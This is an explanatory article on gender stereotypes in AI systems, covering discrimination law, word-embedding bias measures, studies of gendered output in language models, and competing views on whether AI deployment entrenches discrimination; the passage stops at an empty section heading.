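# Gender stereotypes in AI systems and whether deploying AI amplifies discrimination

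## Stereotypes, discrimination and the question about AI

Gender stereotypes in AI systems are patterns in what those systems write, draw, recommend or decide that match common beliefs about women and men. Most present-day AI learns from text, images and records made by people in societies that treated women and men differently, and it picks up some of that difference. A chatbot may make every nurse in its stories a woman. A program that ranks job applicants may score a mother below a father with the same record. Researchers disagree about whether discrimination will grow, shrink or change direction once employers, banks, hospitals and ordinary users rely on these systems, though few deny that such stereotyping happens.

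UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, warned in a June 2024 explainer that the people and data behind AI "can perpetuate, widen, or reduce gender equality gaps". The explainer cited an analysis of 133 AI systems by a research centre at the Haas business school in Berkeley, which found gender bias in about 44 per cent of them. UN Women's opinion piece for Inter Press Service, *AI is Already Rewriting Reality for Billions of People* (2026), opens with the same figure. The percentage depends on how the researchers chose the systems (a collection of publicly reported scandals would produce a far higher percentage than a random sample), and an analysis already in circulation in mid-2024 can't cover the models of late 2026. "Gender bias" could also mean a sexist short story, a worse diagnosis or a rejected job application, and each of those requires different evidence.

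### What a gender stereotype is

OHCHR's *Gender stereotypes and Stereotyping and women's rights* (2014), a fact sheet from the UN human rights office, defines a stereotype as a generalised view about attributes that people have or ought to have. EIGE, the European Union's gender equality institute, defines stereotyping as ascribing attributes or roles to an individual woman or man solely because she is a woman or he is a man. A gender stereotype is thus a widely shared belief about what women or men are or should be like, which people apply to individuals.

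*Women at Work* (Heilman, Caleo and Manzi, 2023), a review of research on gender and employment, distinguishes descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about how women and men are, from prescriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about how they should be. The two kinds do different harm, but their content is much the same. People tend to see men as assertive, independent and ambitious, and women as helpful, sensitive and warm. Most of these traits are compliments, so a stereotype can lose someone a job without being insulting.

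Descriptive beliefs cause harm by shaping expectations. A manager who thinks that running a building site takes force, and that women are gentle, expects a female applicant to do badly before reading her application. That expectation then affects what the manager notices and remembers, and how the manager interprets the evidence. Prescriptive beliefs cause harm when the applicant doesn't fit the stereotype. If she is plainly forceful, the manager may accept that she could do the work but still mark her down as cold, because the manager believes a woman ought not to behave like that. Anyone who tests an AI system therefore needs to look for both lower expectations of women and penalties for women who break the norm. A test that only checks which jobs a system pairs with which names will miss the penalties.

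These beliefs probably come from the traditional roles of women as carers and men as breadwinners. Occupational segregation, the uneven spread of women and men across occupations, continues to provide examples of these roles. In the United States, the three most common occupations for women are still schoolteacher, nurse and secretary or administrative assistant. Some beliefs have changed more than others. Eagly and colleagues, in an analysis described by Heilman and colleagues, examined American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018. They found that the perceived gap in competence between men and women faded, the belief that men are more assertive and ambitious hardly changed, and the belief that women are warmer grew stronger. Haines and colleagues repeated a study from the early 1980s some thirty years later and found minimal change in how people described the typical man and woman.

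Human rights bodies now treat stereotypes as a problem in their own right. *CEDAW at 45* (Ortego, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing the UN convention on discrimination against women, a treaty with 189 state parties, adopted a general recommendation on gender stereotypes in October 2026.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

A stereotype is a belief, and discrimination is something that people or institutions do. The European Union's law on equal treatment at work, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), has clear definitions of its two forms. (American lawyers use "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" for roughly the same pair.)

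Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of sex. If a man and a woman send equally good applications for a warehouse supervisor's post, a recruiter who interviews only the man because the job "needs a man" discriminates directly. So does an employer who turns a woman away because she is pregnant, since the Directive counts less favourable treatment related to pregnancy or maternity leave as discrimination.

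Indirect discrimination works through a rule that looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-409/16* (2017) concerned a Greek police school that required every candidate, male or female, to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The school refused Maria-Eleni Kalliri's application because she was shorter. The court held that the requirement disadvantaged far more women than men. Such a rule can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of reaching it. The court accepted that keeping the police force working was a legitimate aim, but doubted that the height requirement was appropriate or necessary. It reasoned that some police work, such as directing traffic, takes no great strength, that height is a poor guide to strength, and that the school could have tested candidates'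 physical ability instead. It left the final decision to the Greek courts.

Both definitions apply fairly easily to software. A screening program that lowers a score when a CV mentions a women's chess club resembles the warehouse recruiter. A program that deducts points for every gap in employment, and never receives the applicant's sex, looks more like the height rule, because women more often stop work to care for children. Neither definition mentions intent, so lack of intent is not a defence. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the Directive also shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

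An unequal outcome isn't discrimination by itself. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan propose asking whether a disparity between groups is justified and whether it is harmful. They mostly avoid the word "bias" in that chapter because statisticians already use it for an estimate that is wrong on average. A system without statistical bias can still treat people unfairly. For example, a system may correctly report that women in some trade leave sooner on average. An employer who holds that against a woman with no plans to leave is judging her by her group, which economists call statistical discrimination.

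### How an AI system learns

Programmers can't write down every rule for recognising a cat, let alone for judging an essay, so they let the computer work from examples, called training data. The computer uses these examples to build a model, a very large set of numbers that summarises their patterns, and applies it to new cases. The textbook's *Introduction* warns that examples of human behaviour almost always carry past prejudice and existing inequality, and that a method for finding patterns will find those too. If a company wants a model that picks out good employees and uses old performance reviews to define "good", the model learns what managers praised, along with whatever they got wrong about women.

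A language model is an AI system that learns to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. With enough training, it can use this ability to write, answer questions, give advice and judge other people's writing. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of existing text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts that text better. In post-training, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples and preferences to make the model helpful and acceptable. For instance, people may write answers or pick the better of two replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards what they wrote or chose. Some authors call this stage alignment. A finished model therefore reflects both text written by millions of strangers and one company's decisions about how it should behave, and these two influences can have opposite effects on how it treats gender.

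UN Women reports that Beyza Doğuç, an artist from Ankara, asked an AI system for a story about a doctor and a nurse. The system made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, and it kept to stereotypical roles through further prompts. When Doğuç asked why, the system's reply attributed this to its training data. The explanation is plausible, but the reply is weak evidence for it, because a language model generates likely text when it describes its own workings, just as it does when it writes a story.

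If the doctor and nurse example did harm, it did so through portrayal, meaning how a system depicts women and men and what readers may come to believe. No one lost a job over it. Harm through allocation arises when a system helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. In the same explainer, Natacha Sangwa, a Rwandan student, says that women often get inaccurate answers from AI diagnostic tools because the tools miss symptoms that differ in women. That would be a serious harm of allocation, but Sangwa offers no figures. Employment law mostly covers allocation. Advice falls somewhere between portrayal and allocation. A chatbot that steers a girl away from engineering only produces words, but the words may change what she applies for, and the Directive's ban on discrimination does extend to vocational guidance.

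### Reproducing, amplifying and entrenching

People who say AI "perpetuates" stereotypes may mean any of three things. Suppose 70 of every 100 bookkeepers in a model's training text are women.

- The model reproduces the stereotype if about 70 of every 100 bookkeepers in its own stories are women.
- It amplifies the stereotype if the number is 90. Bias amplification is the amount by which the link between gender and some other trait is stronger in the output than in the training data, and researchers have several formulas for it.
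- It entrenches the stereotype if its use changes society, or holds back a change that was under way, so that the next body of text and records is more lopsided than it would otherwise have been. Young men who read the stories might stop applying for bookkeeping jobs, for example.

The number could also be 50, or 30, if post-training pushed the model away from its data.

It is easy to test whether an AI system reproduces stereotypes, since anyone can ask it for a hundred stories and count the stereotypical roles. Showing amplification also requires a count in the training data, and without one even a striking result is weak evidence. Doğuç's system assigned the stereotypical role every time, which hints at amplification because no real hospital is that uniform. But the result came from one person's session, and nobody compared the stories with the training data.

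Showing that an AI system entrenches stereotypes requires evidence that readers, applicants or employers acted differently because of it, and that the difference carried into later data. Measuring the model's output cannot establish either. The textbook's *Introduction* describes the mechanism, a feedback loop, using the predicted sale prices that the property company Zillow publishes. A low prediction may put buyers off, which reduces demand, so the house sells for less and the sale seems to confirm the prediction. Stereotypes can be self-fulfilling in the same way and last a long time without open discrimination, so the chapter urges care about adding machine learning to the loop. The chapter shows how entrenchment could work, but not how often it happens or how large the effect is.

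Entrenchment also does not depend on amplification. A model that copied its data perfectly could still entrench a stereotype if the data were old and many employers used the model. Beliefs about women's competence changed a good deal between 1946 and 2018, and a hiring tool trained on records from the 1980s would reproduce that decade's judgments today. A model could also exaggerate a stereotype wildly with little effect on society, if it did so only in fiction that few people read and no employer uses.

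### Audit experiments and the human baseline

Researchers mostly use audit experiments to test whether a system treats women and men differently. They make two copies of an application that differ only in the details that signal gender, usually the first name and the pronouns. Social scientists have long sent such pairs to employers and counted the replies. To test a language model, researchers give it each copy and ask for a score, a salary or a decision on whether to interview. They repeat this many times because the model can answer the same request differently. If the copies with women's names average 71 points and those with men's names average 74, the names account for the difference, provided there are enough trials to rule out chance. Names can also signal age, class and ethnicity, so careful researchers use many different names.

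Because the two applicants in an audit are alike in everything but gender, the method detects direct discrimination but misses indirect discrimination. Under the Greek police school's height rule, for example, a man and a woman who are both 1.75 metres tall would pass, and a man and a woman who are both 1.65 metres tall would fail. An audit would find no gap, even though the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the rule disadvantaged far more women than men. To detect such a rule, a researcher needs results for the real pool of applicants, which usually only the employer or the software company has.

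Suppose a model marks women down by three points when it scores job applications. Whether using it increases discrimination depends on the human baseline, which is how the people who would otherwise have read the applications treat women and men in the same task. Using the model halves the discrimination if human recruiters mark women down by six points, but introduces discrimination if they don't mark women down at all.

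There is some reason to expect models to outperform people. The *Introduction* reports that statistical models have been more accurate than human judgment in many head-to-head comparisons on fixed tasks. It cites Gates, Perry and Zorn, who found in 2002 that automated underwriting of home loans was both more accurate and less racially unequal. The chapter also cautions that people deliberately disregard some facts, which a model built only for accuracy would not do. For example, young defendants reoffend more often, but judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for it because they regard the young as less to blame.

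There is no single human baseline for gender, either. Heilman and colleagues conclude that women remain less likely than similarly qualified men to get the better-rewarded jobs, but they stress that discrimination against women is not found everywhere. It depends partly on whether people think of the job as a man's. A comparison between a model and human recruiters must therefore use the same occupation and task. An employer also can't legally defend a three-point gap by pointing out that the previous recruiter was worse, because the Directive compares the treatment of women with the treatment of men.

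### Three views of what follows

- On the first view, AI deployed in an unequal society takes in that society's stereotypes, applies them on a large scale and so entrenches discrimination.
- On the second view, well-built AI can reduce discrimination now, because people can measure and correct a model more easily than they can correct thousands of human decision-makers.
- On the third view, AI training, and post-training above all, has already tipped the balance, so that current models favour women over equally qualified men.

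UN Women's position is closest to the first view, though it leaves room for the second. *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (Hunt, 2026) reports the organization's call to build gender equality into every stage of AI's development, deployment and governance, which would make little sense if developers could do nothing. Doğuç takes a firmer position and told UN Women that "we must first address gender bias in our society".

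The views differ on factual questions that researchers can investigate. These include whether models exaggerate the stereotypes in their data or only copy them, which sex models favour and in which jobs, and how systems already in use have affected applicants, borrowers and patients. The views also differ on whether people adopt the stereotypes they see in AI output, and whether engineers can fix a model if the society that supplies its data doesn't change.

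## How stereotypes pass from text and images into AI systems

A language model picks up gender stereotypes as a by-product of learning to predict words. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model makes fewer errors by giving "she" the higher probability. It learns the useful association between "queen" and "she" in the same way, and nothing in pre-training marks one pattern as a definition and the other as a stereotype.

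### Words as positions in space

Word embeddings, a technique that spread in the 2010s, show the process in its simplest form. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents one word. A program works out the list from the words that appear around that word in a huge body of text, so words with similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Each list also describes an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions. Researchers usually measure how alike two words are by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their arrows:

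$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so that only direction counts. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "nurse" is (0.60, 0.80), "she" is (0.80, 0.60) and "he" is (0.96, 0.28). All three arrows have length 1. The similarity is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96 for "nurse" and "she", and 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.28 = 0.80 for "nurse" and "he", so "nurse" is closer to "she".

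Simply counting word pairs would give the wrong picture of gender stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend not to mention a gender that readers would expect. Embeddings can avoid this problem because they use all the contexts in which a word appears, and "nurse" appears in contexts similar to those of "she".

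A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so arithmetic can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen". "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" takes its title from an analogy that the same arithmetic completed in an embedding built from Google News articles, with "homemaker" as the answer. A program then searched for pairs of words x and y that fit "she is to x as he is to y". It scored each pair by the cosine similarity between the differences she − he and x − y, and gave a score of zero to any pair whose words were too far apart in meaning.

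Ten American crowd workers judged each of the 150 pairs the search produced. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, and at least half found 72 appropriate, such as queen–king. The famous analogy makes the embedding look more sexist than the full list does. Stereotyped pairs made up about a fifth of the list, even though the search was designed to find the pairs most closely aligned with gender.

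Occupations provide stronger evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupation words along the line from "she" to "he" and compared their positions with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was. The correlation was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. The positions also correlated at 0.81 with those in a second embedding, trained on web pages with a different method, so the pattern wasn't specific to one newspaper archive.

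Words that don't mention gender can also carry associations with it. In the news embedding, "receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". A program that reads CVs with the names and pronouns removed could still infer a candidate's sex from the sports listed. They also proposed a way to subtract gender from words that ought to be neutral.

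### Testing for an association

Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not report. People sort words as fast as they can, and they sort faster when two categories they link in their minds share a key. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan built an equivalent test for word embeddings that uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time. *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2017.

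Their Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, X and Y (say male and female words), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say career and family words). For any target word t, the first step is to find how much closer it lies to A than to B:

$$s(t,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(t,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(t,b)$$

The effect size d then compares the two sets of targets, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread) of s across all the target words:

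$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{t \in X \cup Y}\,s(t,A,B)}$$

An invented example with four target words shows how it works.

| Target word | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | Difference s |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| man | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| she | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
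| woman | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.12 |

The male words average 0.10 and the female words −0.10, a gap of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four differences is about 0.105, so d is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the test regroups the target words in every possible way. Real tests use longer lists, but these four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways. Only the real split gives a gap this large, so the probability of getting it by chance is one in six. That is weak evidence despite the large effect size, which is why *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns against treating a large d as proof of statistical significance.

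Caliskan-Islam and colleagues first confirmed that the test worked on harmless associations. In the word embedding, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment on people. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41). The embedding also reproduced a result from an online test of 38,797 people, who linked female names with family more than with careers.

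The researchers then compared each occupation's gender association with the share of women who held that job, according to US government statistics. In the *Science* version the correlation was 0.90. The embedding had learned roughly which jobs have a higher share of women from ordinary web text that nobody had chosen for the purpose.

Some associations that algorithms learn from text are accurate, which makes the problem harder to define. The 2016 draft uses "bias" neutrally for any regularity that an algorithm finds, and "prejudice" for regularities with harmful consequences. A link between "nurse" and "she" reflects who works in nursing, but it can disadvantage men when a program uses it to rank applicants for nursing jobs. An algorithm can't identify harmful regularities from text alone, because the harm depends on how people use the result.

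The test's effect sizes aren't directly comparable with those from human volunteers, because an embedding pools the writing of many people and the test can't show how much individuals vary. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias, as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes.

### Later models and a distorted record

These experiments used older word embeddings, which give a word one list of numbers whatever sentence it appears in. A current language model computes new numbers for each word in its context, and post-training changes what the model does with them. A stereotype can even reverse from one model to a later one. In *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI* (The Gradient, 2024), Yennie Jun reports asking several generations of OpenAI's models to complete sentences about what a man or a woman works as. GPT-2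 mostly gave the job of software engineer to men, while GPT-4 mostly gave it to women. Researchers therefore have to test what a chatbot produces, because they can't infer its stereotypes from its training text alone.

Despite the close match with employment statistics, text and images online misrepresent the ages of women and men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every source, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. In production and service industries, women were the older group in every census year the researchers checked, yet Google Images still showed the men as older.

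Photo filters, or the assumptions of the people who judged the photographs, might explain part of this age gap. But the gap remained when the researchers used celebrities' recorded birth dates. In images from IMDb, a film database, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones, though this probably reflects whom the film industry hires as much as it reflects the internet. The age gap between men and women was also wider for occupations with higher status and pay, but these correlations were small, at around 0.1.

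Text had the same slant. Across 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", the strength of GPT-2's association with men had a correlation of 0.87 with the strength of its association with older age. Guilbeault and colleagues then tested for the pattern in ChatGPT, which people use at work. In June 2024 they had it write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using the small model GPT-4o mini. The résumés were for 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

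ChatGPT next scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* simplified the result by reporting that the women's résumés got lower scores. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or about one point over 25 years. Older men therefore scored highest, but young women outscored young men. The résumés differed in content as well as in name, so this was not strictly an audit experiment. It does show how one system can write a résumé with less experience for a woman and then give her a lower score because of it. The same paper also tested how such pictures affect people's beliefs, as Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had done in *Online images amplify gender bias*.

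### Words that have nothing to do with people

Gender associations extend well beyond jobs and names. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) examined about 103,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models, from early embeddings to recent ones. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they drew a line from female to male words (five pairs, including "woman" and "man") and measured where every other term fell along it. They then compared each term's position with human ratings of its concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

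Abstract terms tended to have masculine associations in all 12 models. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness rating of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. The pattern also held within nearly every subject area. Among words for acts of communication, for example, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were among the most feminine and concrete, while "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were among the most masculine and abstract. Similar patterns appeared in nine other languages, though five had only small sets of ratings.

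Images suggest one reason why abstract words are associated with men. Photographers can't photograph an abstract idea such as justice, so they photograph a person instead. Google image searches for abstract words returned pictures of people more often than searches for concrete words did, and about 67 per cent of the faces in some 11 million images were male. Searches for abstract words would therefore return more pictures of men even if men made up the same share of faces for both kinds of word.

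The effect is small. The average correlation across the models was −0.17, so gender associations account for about 3 per cent of the variation in concreteness. The effect was about as strong in people as in AI systems. When volunteers named the first words that came to mind for a cue, abstract cues drew more masculine words, with an average correlation of −0.18. Three chatbot models that did the same task had correlations of −0.22 (Llama 3), −0.18 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and −0.14 (Mistral). The models therefore seem to reproduce the human association, with little sign that they amplify it. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan also describe an analysis by Dodson and colleagues of more than half a million LinkedIn recommendations, in which people were more likely to describe men in abstract terms and women in concrete ones. A model that drafted such recommendations could repeat this pattern even if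 it never paired a woman with the wrong job, though the new paper doesn't test that.

### Answering a question and writing a script

A model can accurately answer which gender usually does a job and still give that job to a different gender in a story. The most thorough evidence comes from *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank-led study. Few surveys outside the West cover who does which work, so the researchers first built a human baseline by recruiting 695 adults through Facebook advertisements (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States). Each person rated who most often does each of 22 roles in their country, on a five-point scale from almost always men (−2) to almost always women (+2). Twelve roles were occupations, such as engineer and hairdresser, and ten were domestic, such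 as grocery shopping.

The respondents were disproportionately young, urban and educated, but their answers matched official figures fairly well where such figures existed. In the United States, the correlation with employment statistics was 0.95 across the 12 occupations. In India, it was 0.89 for formal jobs and close to zero for informal ones, where official surveys tend to undercount women.

Kazemi and colleagues then tested eight models: GPT-5.1, four general open-weight models (which anyone can download) and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. In the direct test, the researchers asked the survey question. In the media test, they asked for a script, podcast or similar piece about, say, "an Indian person" working as a doctor, without mentioning gender, and recorded whether the main character was a man or a woman.

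Asked directly, the five general models agreed well with local people, with an average correlation of 0.81. Their answers implied that men do 44 per cent of the work across the 22 roles. When the same models wrote media, 66 per cent of the characters were men. (The 44 per cent rests on an assumed conversion, in which "most often men" counts as 75 per cent male, so the comparison is approximate.) The shift varied greatly by language:

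| Country and language of the request | Male share when asked directly (%) | Male share in generated media (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5 | 84.4 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1 | 71.9 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6 | 62.4 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8 | 50.3 |
| United States, English | 41.1 | 51.3 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9 | 51.3 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| India, English | 46.6 | 51.3 |

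The shifts in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili were too large to be explained by chance. The American shift was borderline, and the other four could be noise. A developer who tested only in English would have seen a nearly even cast for all four countries and missed the problem for users who write in Hindi.

The male shift differs somewhat from stereotyping, because the models made men the default main character more than they assigned women to stereotypically female work. The biggest changes came in work that people associate with women. Cooks went from 16 per cent male in direct answers to 79 per cent in media, although the Yoruba translation confused a cook with a police officer, so the figure is less reliable. Characters who played with children or shopped for groceries also became much more male, against the usual stereotype, while legislators and doctors became somewhat more female. A reader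 of such scripts would encounter fewer women overall.

Kazemi and colleagues compare the result with film and television because a model that writes a script presumably draws on the scripts in its training data. If so, its cast should resemble casts on screen more than the actual workforce. Reviews of film and television find that casts are about 75 per cent male, and the models' 66 per cent lies between that and the figure for the direct answers. They add that scripts and subtitles from Nigeria's film industry dominate the Yoruba stories available online. One study of 232 Nigerian films found that only 18 per cent of female characters had paid work.

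One of the eight models somewhat supports this explanation. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model adapted with conversations mostly from pregnant women and new mothers, was the only one to shift towards women. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with a similar design but different data, shifted strongly towards men.

Still, nobody counted the men and women in the models' training data, so the study shows that models depart from local beliefs but can't show whether they amplify bias in that data. Grammar may contribute to the results in Hindi, where verb forms mark gender and speakers often use the masculine for an unspecified person. Yoruba and Swahili have no separate words for "he" and "she", which rules out that explanation but makes characters' gender harder to measure. An AI classifier identified each character's gender, and the two people who checked a sample of its work read English translations, which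 may have translated a neutral pronoun as "he".

The researchers also tried to correct the shift by adding an instruction to the request. One asked for balanced representation, and another told the model not to "default to a male protagonist". Both made every model except UlizaLlama3 overshoot towards women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 under the first instruction and to −0.09 under the second. A negative correlation means that the model tended to cast more women in the roles local people see as men's than in other roles. Neither instruction contains any information about which roles men and women hold, so a model can satisfy it by casting women in every role. A third instruction asked the model to match the real demographics of the role in that country. It avoided the overshoot but brought no reliable improvement.

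Kazemi and colleagues call such instructions brittle in this sense, and they add that no instruction can settle the right cast. A model that matches the survey repeats local beliefs that people may be trying to change, while one that always writes a gender-balanced cast applies its developer's preference in another country.

### Stories for daughters and sons

A request can also bring in a stereotype when it mentions the reader's gender. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for short bedtime stories in English for a daughter or a son, keeping the requests otherwise the same. They repeated this comparison across 12 storyteller roles, from mother to family doctor, and 35 countries of family origin, and kept 62,873 stories. They then counted words from published dictionaries of agency (stereotypically male traits such as assertiveness) and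 communion (stereotypically female traits such as warmth).

Stories for sons had 8.5 per cent more agency words and 6.7 per cent fewer communion words. They had 19 per cent more words for high assertiveness and 14 per cent fewer for high sociability. The overall pattern held for every storyteller, every country and all 15 models with enough usable stories, though the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to be sure of. Stories for sons had about 35 agency words per thousand, compared with 32 otherwise. That is one extra agency word in every two or three 150-word stories, which a parent would be unlikely to notice on a given evening.

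Word counts are also only a rough guide to what happens in a story. When three people read 50 matched pairs of stories, their judgments of warmth agreed fairly well with the dictionary counts (a correlation of 0.67), but their judgments of agency hardly did (0.25, which could be due to chance). The finding about warmth is therefore more secure than the one about agency. Muthukumarana and colleagues didn't compare the models with human storytellers, whose stories may well show the same patterns.

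The researchers also looked for the mechanism inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They could easily read the child's gender from the model's internal numbers at the end of the request. But replacing those numbers with the ones from the opposite request didn't reliably change the count of agency and communion words. The experiment therefore located information about the child's gender in the model without showing how that information altered the story.

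## The view that AI deployed in an unequal society entrenches discrimination

On the first of the three views, AI could reverse progress towards equality as well as slow it. Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020), in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, warned that AI could "set back decades of advances in equal rights and civil liberty". Some who hold this view would keep certain systems out of use, while others, including UN Women, would allow them with conditions.

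### Bias as a social problem

By 2018 many researchers were trying to define fairness mathematically and adjust models to meet the definition. Powles and Nissenbaum objected to this whole effort in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They complained that academics and companies had "latched onto fairness as the objective", and that deference to engineers had narrowed how lawyers, ethicists and journalists thought about AI.

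Powles and Nissenbaum wrote that "bias is a social problem" and that trying to solve it "within the logic of automation is always going to be inadequate". They added that a successful repair can make matters worse. In their example, a developer can reduce a facial recognition system's errors on women of colour by adding more photographs of them, but this also makes the system better at watching them. They argue that an earlier question is therefore missing from the debate over technical repair: "Should we be building these systems at all?" They want accountability mechanisms outside the companies, open to citizens, with the power to stop automated systems that do society too much harm.

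The argument for withholding a system depends heavily on what the system is for. The facial recognition example supports it because a person may be better off if a surveillance system fails to recognise her. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a diagnostic tool that misses women's symptoms, since those women would benefit from a more accurate one.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin makes a related argument about race. AAIHS's *Race After Technology*, a review of her 2019 book of the same name, quotes her definition of the New Jim Code, a term that refers to the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. It covers new technologies that "reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but that people see as "more objective or progressive" than what came before. One of her examples is the finding by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues that a word embedding put European American names closer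 to pleasant words. The same reasoning applies to gender. A woman turned down by a manager may suspect prejudice and complain, but she has less reason to suspect it if a computer scores her 58 out of 100.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, offers a more constructive version of this view in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). He starts from the mathematical result that if two groups differ in how often some outcome occurs, an imperfect score can't both mean the same thing for each group and produce the same error rates in each. Researchers who look only at the moment of decision therefore have to choose which kind of unfairness to accept. Green wants them to also ask what social conditions produced the difference and how the decision affects people who score badly. A government could then address those conditions, or change the decision so that a low score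 does less harm.

Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that an AI system either helps reproduce inequality or is meant to counter it. Sociologists hold that inequality persists because people and institutions continually reproduce it. On this account, a developer who simply fits a model to the available records has taken a side, intentionally or not.

### Withholding a system or setting conditions

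Powles and Nissenbaum want the power to refuse. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026), an October report on AI in the United States, treats refusal as one remedy among several. The institute describes four mechanisms that recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people:

- The systems learn from an unequal past.
- They encode stereotypes and produce gendered output.
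- They present the output as objective, which makes bias harder to detect.
- Biased output becomes part of the data on which developers train the next model.

One of the institute's examples is the risk scores that courts use in sentencing and release decisions. Developers built and tested the scoring tools mainly on men. In validation studies of two tools, women had lower rearrest rates than men with the same score, so a judge who relied on the score would have overestimated the risk a woman posed. To correct this, the developer would have to give the same answers less weight when the defendant is a woman, and hiding the defendant's sex from the tool would prevent that.

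The Gender Equity Policy Institute argues that because the mechanisms differ, the responses must too. Some systems need more representative data, and others should predict something else. Still others need independent testing, sector-specific rules or limits on where they can be used.

UN Women's call to build gender equality into every stage of AI amounts to asking for conditions on its deployment. For the June 2026 UN News article *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, Carmo interviewed Jayathma Wickramanayake, who leads UN Women's work on digital technologies. She said that models take their bias from "decades of text written by people, about people", and called the outcome "a real policy gap that was left wide open". This places the blame on governments and companies for not acting, and implies that they still can. UN Women also says that AI can detect stereotypes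 and broaden representation if people design and use it with care.

In *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report, Seo and Chung start from a similar premise, that "AI does not enter a vacuum", and expect AI to deepen inequality at work unless someone intervenes. Much of their argument would hold even if every model were free of stereotypes. Unpaid care leaves women less time to learn to use AI, and women hold more of the part-time, fixed-term and gig jobs that employers cut first. Colleagues may also judge women harshly for using AI. Seo and Chung cite a study in which British evaluators saw identical CVs written with AI support and were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's.

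The CV study supports a narrow claim about evaluators. The larger claim, that all these pressures add up and reinforce each other, comes from a theoretical framework and has not yet been tested. Seo and Chung don't regard the outcome as fixed ("Technology is not deterministic"). They propose questions for each stage of adoption, such as who receives the funding, what counts as success, and whether employment law and trade unions can deal with the harm. They also want the state to distribute the risks and benefits.

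The two camps are closer than they look, because a condition on deployment does little unless somebody can stop a system that fails to meet it. If somebody has that power, the conditional position includes the power to withhold deployment. The UN Women appeal that Carmo describes doesn't specify who would have that power.

### Where the figure of 44 per cent comes from

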